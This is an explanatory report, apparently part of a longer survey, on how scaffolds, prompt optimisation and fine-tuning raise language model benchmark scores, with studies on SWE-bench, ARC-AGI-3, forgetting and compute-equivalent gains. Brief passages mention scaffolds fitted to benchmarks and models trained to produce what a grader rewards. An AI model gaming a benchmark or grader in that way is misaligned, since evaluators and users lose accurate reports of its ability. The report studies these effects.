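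Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored only 22.6% on the easier level when it had to write the whole plan first. That was about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold, and clearly below its score with the planner, actor and rater. Because the planner, actor and rater had the same tools, this second gap shows that the way a scaffold organises the work can matter a great deal for some models. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, by contrast, were only 4 points apart on the easier level and 6 on the harder one.

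The gap was even larger in an earlier comparison on SWE-bench Verified. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

The same model can still score very differently depending on the software around it. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as looking things up, comparing options and making plans. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of them in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, but only 10 in Alibaba's Qwen Code. The newer GPT-6 Sol passed 30 in Codex and 25 in Qwen Code. Part of that smaller gap may come from the reasoning setting, which was high in Codex and medium in Qwen Code.

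### Where they made little difference

METR measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and critics have suspected that commercial coding products would do much better. In February 2026 METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of them (50.7%), and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

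The METR researcher looked for faults that could have lowered the products' scores. Some correct answers had failed because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Raising the budget for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The products were still at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version that might suit Codex better.

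Two other coding studies found similarly modest differences. Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and no two scaffolds differed by more than 8 points on the same model. The largest difference was barely small enough to be due to chance. Arjmandi ran each of two models on 80 private coding tasks, both in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's scaffold, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. The 95% interval for Opus runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

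Most such comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once. Since agents rarely take exactly the same steps twice, some tasks change from pass to fail even when the setup stays the same. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%.

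Four of the models were also tested on about 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. But no scaffold was best for every model. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, while Qwen3.8-27B did worst in OpenCode on the larger set.

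*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, differences between three models for 2.7%, and differences between three scaffolds for 0.3%. The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a scaffold called Pi.

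### Why the studies disagree

Large gaps often start from a weak baseline. Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold did not use highly task-specific prompts or extra attempts. The 62.2% came from the best entry on a public leaderboard, where top scaffolds often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the loop's design with the effects of extra computation and human knowledge of the benchmark. A scaffold can score even lower if it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

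Better models may also need less help on familiar kinds of work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified from several sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in a scaffold with more tools. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own scaffold. The sources did not always use the same settings, so this is only rough evidence of a shrinking gap. The gap may not always shrink. In the GAIA study, Opus, the strongest Claude model tested, gained at least as much from planning scaffolds on the harder level as the weaker Claude models did.

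The type of task matters too. Most of the studies that found small differences tested coding, where a capable model can do nearly everything from a command line. GAIA and *EverydayBench* cover a wider range of work, and the scaffolds used on GAIA gave the models different ways to use the web. Even within coding, a scaffold can help on some tasks and hurt on others. In Arjmandi's study, Opus scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold on 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

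Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which often runs a model both in a general scaffold and in one made for the benchmark. The specialised scaffolds usually raised accuracy, and in the strongest cases they matched the general scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After adjusting for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did.

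This result seems to contradict *SWE-Bench Pro V2* because the two analyses compare different things. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* measured only whether three general coding scaffolds solved the tasks. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, and they also gave scaffolds credit for reaching the same accuracy at lower cost. They caution that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted, meaning their advantage might disappear on other tasks.

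### ARC-AGI-3 and fitting a scaffold to the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. At each turn the model sees one or more coloured grids and a list of possible actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The model earns credit for completing levels, but less if it needs more actions than a human baseline.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose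 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, now reports results in two setups. Its Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, including preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives scores for both on games that are not public:

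| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

In the Standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. With the adapter, it made almost no difference, though scores so close to 100% had little room to rise. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

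*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a Provider Adapter in November 2026. It scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The remaining 30-point gap shows how much a score can depend on whether the scaffold suits the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, and the Standard harness removes most of it.

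The adapter is fitted to the developer's models, which is different from fitting a scaffold to the games themselves. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made this distinction in response to OpenAI's July results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. Scaffolds that are made to solve the benchmark, or that contain knowledge of its format, are not allowed.

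A test with Duke University shows why the rule exists. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The scaffold supplied a strategy for one game, so the high score was little evidence of how the model would do on another.

A scaffold that contains a general method is harder to judge. Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues present in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has a model write the apparent rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95.35% on the same public games where OpenAI's two settings had given 38.3%. The method could plausibly work on other games. But developers can study the public games while they build a scaffold, and when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran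 it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Schema's score on unseen games could therefore be much lower.

### Can models improve their own scaffolds?

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models can do this engineering themselves and whether the improvements carry over to new games. They gave a model programming tools and asked it to write a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3. Twice, without human help, the same model played five development games in that scaffold, received the scores and records of play, and revised the code. The researchers also ran every version on 20 other games, whose results the model never saw. They repeated the process 27 times with models from seven families.

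On the five development games, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points. On the 20 unseen games, they raised it by 2.80 points, from about 24.5, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero or a useful gain. Fifteen of the 27 scaffolds got better on the unseen games and 12 got worse. Some of these changes were noise, since repeated runs of one unchanged scaffold typically varied by about four points.

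The models could write good scaffolds, and the best came close to a perfect score. They were worse at deciding when to leave one unchanged, and no model ever kept the previous version. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked whichever version had done best on the development games, the gain on unseen games rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule after the experiment, so it too needs a new test. The models also made only two revisions based on five games, and a longer process might do better.

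### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can account for a scaffold's effect on a score only if they know which scaffold was used. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of checking, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

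They then examined eight well-known papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer or programming tests. A single auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66, though another auditor might have given somewhat different scores.

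None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none identified the software environment precisely enough for someone else to recreate it. The audit's scaffold entry covers the scaffold's name and version, the prompt, the tools, the limits on steps, tokens or time, and the environment. Papers should report cost as well, because without it a reader cannot tell whether a score came from one attempt at each task or from the best of a thousand.

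## How does fine-tuning on one task raise its score, and at what cost?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while prompts and scaffolds change its input. The effects of fine-tuning therefore remain after the prompt is removed, and they can extend to tasks that the training was not meant to affect.

### From examples to new weights

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by example. The developer collects N questions xᵢ with the answers yᵢ that the model should give, and adjusts the weights θ to lower a quantity called the loss. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

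L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x₁; θ) + log p(y₂ | x₂; θ) + … + log p(y_N | x_N; θ)]

An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so its loss is a sum over them. A correct token to which the model gave probability 0.2 adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1. The training program repeats four steps:

1. It takes a small batch of examples and feeds the model each question together with its correct answer.
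2. At every position in the answer, it reads off the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and adds up the loss.
3. It computes the gradient ∇L, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.
4. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ becomes θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate.

An epoch is one pass through all the examples. Every token of the answer counts in the loss, so the model learns the expected layout as well as the content.

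Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 64, B and A together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. The constant α scales the addition to W.

This saving barely reduces performance on typical business tasks. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine open models on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. Full fine-tuning always reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When they trained two 8-billion-parameter models both ways and graded the outputs, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning. Raising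 LoRA's rank above 64 hardly helped.

### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no model answers, only a way to check attempts. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers and a program gives each one a reward r, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In the version that Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, each answer's advantage is essentially its reward compared with the rest of its group:

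Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

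If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Tiwari and colleagues saw this effect in a path-finding puzzle that their starting model almost never solved. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's score stayed near zero for about 250 training steps. When they also used a prompt optimizer to rewrite the instructions based on where the attempted paths had gone wrong, the model began to succeed after about 50 steps.

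### How many examples does it take?

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B separately on 30 tasks, including legal classification, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. For each task they used seven amounts of data, from 50 examples to 5,000. The median accuracy over the tasks was:

| Training examples | Median accuracy |
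|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% |
| 50 | 67.0% |
| 100 | 70.2% |
| 200 | 78.4% |
| 500 | 81.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.2% |
| 2,500 | 92.3% |
| 5,000 | 93.7% |

The first 100 examples produced nearly half of the total gain, and the last 2,500 added 1.4 points. Increasing the number of examples to 10,000 made almost no difference on average.

Some of the early gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. Llama scored 26% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, before training, which is worse than guessing, and 88% after. The starting score is also the least certain number in the table. In two repeats with other random seeds, the median started at 56% and 62% but still ended at about 93%.

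The gains varied greatly by task. Accuracy at sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories rose from 33% to 93%, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it rose from 85% to 90%. Accuracy on some tasks improved almost at once, but on others it barely changed until the training set reached a certain size. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% but stayed below three quarters of the human level even with 10,000 examples. A model can learn how to answer such a test from a few thousand questions, but those questions cover only a little of the subject matter.

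Je and Raffel also found a way to estimate how quickly a model will improve at a task, using only 32 labelled examples. They pick examples on which the model is unsure, compute the gradient for each, and measure how closely the gradients point in the same direction. If they do, a weight change that helps with one example tends to help with the others, so a small training set can improve the score substantially. They summarise each task's learning curve by its average height, on a scale where 0 is the starting score and 1 is the best attainable. Their estimates of this height were off by 0.086 on average. The method is less reliable for tasks like MMLU, where the model never gets close to the assumed maximum.

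Training on new examples helps more than repeating old ones. O'Neill and colleagues compared training repeatedly on 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 different ones, keeping the total number of examples processed the same. The larger set gave a lower loss on unseen data in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. With 5,000 examples, this loss was lowest after about two passes through the data and then rose.

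But the score can hold steady or rise while the loss gets worse. This happened to the grades for the models' outputs through eight epochs of training. Those grades should be read with some caution, because the researchers had built the training data by revising answers until they passed the same kind of grading. A model trained on such data learns to produce what the grader rewards, which may differ slightly from what the customer needs.

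### Fine-tuning against prompting on the same model

Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 used different underlying models, but Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same one. They improved Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on six tasks, either by rewriting its prompts with their optimizer GEPA or by changing its weights with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100. The scores on unseen questions, in per cent, were:

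| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
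| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's largest wins came on the two tasks where the model has to search for documents in several rounds. The original prompt for the second search in HotpotQA contained only a request for a query. The prompt GEPA wrote for another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, included an instruction to look for whatever the first search had missed. A capable model can follow that instruction immediately, whereas reinforcement learning has to discover it through trial and error. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where no such instruction was missing.

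The two methods also used different feedback. GEPA's language model received explanations of what had gone wrong, such as error messages, while GRPO received only a number for each attempt. GRPO's one-point gain on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts may reflect that particular training run more than how much a model can learn through changes to its weights.

In 2026, a team that included two of the same researchers concluded that better prompts alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari and colleagues alternated between improving the prompts with GEPA and training the weights with those prompts in place. On a harder version of HoVer, the trained model scored 21.2% with the new prompts and 11.6% with the original prompt. The original model scored 10.6% with the new prompts. The 11.6% may understate what training can do alone, because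 the weights had adapted to prompts that the researchers then removed. But in separate runs, the combination also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. Curves fitted to the results levelled off at 25.0% for the combination and 17.3% for reinforcement learning.

Almost all of the gain on mathematics, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from changing the model's weights. The starting model in that experiment was poor at following instructions, so prompting could help it less.

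Supervised fine-tuning and prompting can also add to each other. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) reports how often a model's chemistry output was chemically valid:

| | Basic prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 72.1% | 97.4% |

The study describes this as diminishing returns, because fine-tuning multiplied the score by 4.6 with the basic prompt and by only 1.9 with the better one. But the score with the better prompt was already 50.3% before fine-tuning, so it could not have doubled. Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the invalid outputs with the better prompt (95%) than with the basic one (67%). A valid output can still be useless, so these figures do not measure the quality of the chemistry.

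A good prompt works better than fine-tuning when the model lacks advice that it could follow, or when there are only a few dozen examples. Prompting also works on models whose weights are not public, and a prompt written for one model can help another. The prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts generated for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. If there are hundreds of examples or a reliable checker, fine-tuning works better for tasks that depend on many small distinctions that are hard to put into words, or on a skill that takes practice.

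### What happens to the model's other abilities?

O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one customer task at a time and then tested them on all four. After eight epochs, training on a task had raised its score by 0.32 to 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the tasks. The fourth barely improved because the models already did it well. Scores on the tasks a model had not trained on all fell, by 0.05 to 0.44.

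Eight epochs is more training than the researchers recommend, so a careful developer should expect smaller losses than these. But even two epochs did some damage. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter models scored about 0.78 on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, and two epochs noticeably lowered the average. In the worst case, Qwen3 8B fell from 0.73 after two epochs on customer support to 0.34 after eight. In about half of the experiments, though, IFEval scores hardly changed with further epochs. LoRA did not protect against the losses. It leaves the original weights in place, but the model still runs with the adapter's changes added.

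A fine-tuned model may score lower on other tasks even if it still has the abilities they test. For example, a model fine-tuned on thousands of support replies may answer any question with a support reply. For someone using the model, the effect is the same as if it had lost those abilities, until they retrain it or remove the adapter.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model harder to teach. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics, then trained them with reinforcement learning on the harder HoVer task. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy on HoVer fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. After the combined training, the model learned HoVer almost as well as one that had skipped the mathematics stage. When the first task was physics, the difference was much smaller, with 19.9% accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.2%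 after the combined training.

The researchers link this to how far training moves a model from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = the average, over text the trained model writes, of log(p_trained / p_base)

The measured difference between the original and trained models is zero if they give every token the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours text that the original would rarely have written. At equal accuracy, the combined method changed the model up to 70% less by this measure than reinforcement learning alone, presumably because the prompts supplied some of what training would otherwise have had to add to the weights. The two methods had similar average scores on tests from other domains, so the smaller change had no obvious advantage there.

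Gains on a target test may also carry over only partly to similar tests. Kaliaperumal reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, but was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, a separate puzzle benchmark. Training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3 could explain this pattern, though the two benchmarks may simply require different skills.

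Mixing tasks during training can limit the trade-off. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained small models to identify relationships in text, such as who works for whom. They trained some only on general texts, some only on literary texts, and some on both. The models trained on both scored about two to three points lower on each kind of text than the models trained only on that kind.

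### Do small specialists still beat the best general models?

In 2026, small fine-tuned models beat large general-purpose models by a wide margin on some narrow tasks. Christou and Tsoumakas measured how well models identify relationships using F1, which combines the share of reported relationships that are correct with the share of real ones that the model finds. Across seven general benchmarks, a fine-tuned Qwen model with only half a billion parameters averaged 0.83, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

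The test was harder for the general models. Their prompts listed the allowed labels but gave no examples, GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, and answers had to match the official labels exactly. The small model had learned the labels from training data and had two examples in its prompt. Those examples were not decisive, because a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 without examples. But many relationship labels depend on the benchmark's own conventions, which a general model might learn from a longer prompt.

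Fine-tuned models could also score poorly because they answered in the wrong format. One 3-billion-parameter model scored zero on both the general and the literary benchmarks because it wrote reasoning markers where the label should have been. Another scored 0.28 without examples and often used labels from the wrong dataset. Versions of both models that were given two examples during training and testing scored about 0.8.

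*OraclePhys* (2026) tested models on finding the critical storey of a building from a description of its structure. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,000 structures scored 0.30 higher than Claude Opus 4.8, even when Opus had 32 solved examples in its prompt. With or without the examples, Opus did about as well as a formula that takes 30 lines of code. On part of the test, a specialist baseline matched the fine-tuned model exactly, so the task may not need a language model.

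Both studies used general models that have since been overtaken. In *FrontierMat* (2026), an October test of materials research, further training in that field raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% without such training, with a margin of error from 48.9% to 58.4%, so the two are effectively tied. The specialised Qwen model is impressive for its size, but its lead over the best general model on this test has nearly disappeared.

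Specialisation also helps little outside the speciality. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a model specialised for making decisions, on 13 general benchmarks. Jev scored above the frontier models' median on three and below it on ten. Some of those gaps were around a point, but Jev trailed by 17.7 points on MathQA, a mathematics test.

None of these comparisons included a frontier model fine-tuned on the same data as the specialist. They show how well a cheap model can score when a company fine-tunes it on a few thousand labelled examples, but they are much weaker evidence of how high a frontier model could score.

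### Predicting abilities from weaker models

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to forecast what stronger models will be able to do. On some benchmarks, weak models all score at the level of guessing, and scores begin to climb only once models pass a certain strength. This makes it hard to predict from weak models' scores whether a stronger model will succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that scores began to climb at a lower model strength when models were fine-tuned than when they were given a few examples in a prompt. More fine-tuning data lowered that point further.

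They described the pattern with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the loss from the model's original training, which is lower for stronger models. B is the score of a model that has not yet begun to improve, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how steeply the score then rises. They next fitted a curve for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

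E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants estimated from the data. To predict when an ordinary few-shot prompt would start to work, they fine-tuned weak models on training sets of different sizes, fitted the curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that such a prompt contains.

They tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, using versions of an open model saved at different points in its training. Every predicted turning point was within 0.1 of the true one in loss. In the best cases, the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the turning point.

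This was easier than a real forecast because the researchers already knew where the turning points were on these four benchmarks. Fine-tuning can also raise a score slightly above chance by teaching the model trivial patterns in the answers, and the fit has to allow for that. The method predicts when few-shot prompting will start to work, but a model that reasons at length or has a good scaffold might succeed sooner.

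## How large is a typical gain, and how can gains on different tests be compared?

Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on MedQA by 8.8 points, and fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's median accuracy on 30 tasks by 44.5 points. These gains can't be compared directly, because the tests differ, one model is far stronger than the other, and GPT-4 had only 18.6 points left to gain. Comparing methods across tests requires a unit that means roughly the same thing on each test, most commonly training computation.

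### Converting a gain into training computation

Models that developers train with more computation do better on most tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues used this to define the compute-equivalent gain of a method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the method.
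2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same computation C, this time with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the method would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide one by the other: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as using five times the training computation would have, and a gain of 1 means it did not help.

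The third step is the hardest, because researchers rarely train a new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues usually looked for an existing larger model that the improved smaller one could beat. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those tests

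C′ / C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

This is a lower bound, since a model without tools might have to be much larger than GPT-3 to match Toolformer. The same reasoning gives a gain above 7 on question answering. Toolformer hardly improved on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

If scores are available for models of several sizes, researchers can fit a curve instead. Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation adds b points to the score. A method that adds g points then has

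compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/b)

A ten-point improvement is equivalent to using about 3 times as much computation if b = 20, and 100 times as much if b = 5. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the method is very good, or that extra training barely raises scores on that test.

Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, is an extreme example. The gain from fine-tuning, estimated from a fitted curve, was 5 on the school mathematics test GSM8K and 1,700 on the harder test MATH. Adding majority voting raised the MATH figure to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these numbers implausibly high. Their summary gives a more cautious figure of over 67 for fine-tuning alone on mathematics, because a small Minerva model beat an ordinary Google model trained with about 67 times as much computation.

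### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Most of the methods had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some were above 20. These are some of their estimates:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model, as a multiple of the original |
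|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
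| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT's training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The computation for training GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million, so many people could afford to improve such a model but not to train one.

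The compute-equivalent gain leaves out the computation needed to run a model, which can be large. A small version of the coding system AlphaCode, writing a million candidate programs per problem, beat a version that had used about 100 times as much training computation but wrote only a thousand. The compute-equivalent gain was over 100, but the small version had to write a thousand times as many programs.

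Many of the gains were also confined to one domain. A calculator helps a model with little besides arithmetic, whereas a training run 20 times as large would improve the model at almost everything. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is based on human raters' preferences, which the model was trained to satisfy.

### How reliable is the measure?

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they place little confidence in any single estimate. Their estimate for chain of thought, for instance, is too high because it comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. This made extra computation look less useful than it is, and chain of thought more useful by comparison.

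When they repeated the calculation with newer Anthropic models, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model scored below the smaller one when neither used chain of thought, so the calculation made no sense. Most of these tests involved less mathematics than the original ones, which probably explains part of the drop in the gain.

Other researchers have found related problems. The third step assumes that scores without the method rise with training computation. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), the accuracy of base models often doesn't rise this way across different model families. The best scores of models with further training rise much more consistently, so these models are a better starting point for the calculation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the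 gain from a better model design depends strongly on the amount of computation and on which older design it is compared with.

The measure also fails when a model without the method cannot do the task at all. No amount of ordinary training would let a model without internet access look up today's news, so C′ does not exist.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead expresses progress in "capability units" that apply across benchmarks. Such a scale suits comparisons between whole models, but is less suitable for a method like adding a calculator, which raises some scores a lot and leaves most unchanged.

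A more recent estimate covers the step from chat models to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) fits a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models to estimate how much more computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across several models and three science and mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

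Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. About half of the gain seemed to come from training and half from extended thinking. These gains multiply, so if the total gain were tenfold, each half would be a factor of about 3. Extended thinking also made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text.

These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on. About a tenth of the benchmarks in its collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and one creative writing test showed barely any.

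### Who has already done the elicitation?

How much a tester can add depends on how much the developer has already done. In 2024, METR measured the two contributions separately on 195 agent tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs, easy hacking challenges, numerical estimates and science questions with web access. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents, and it allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

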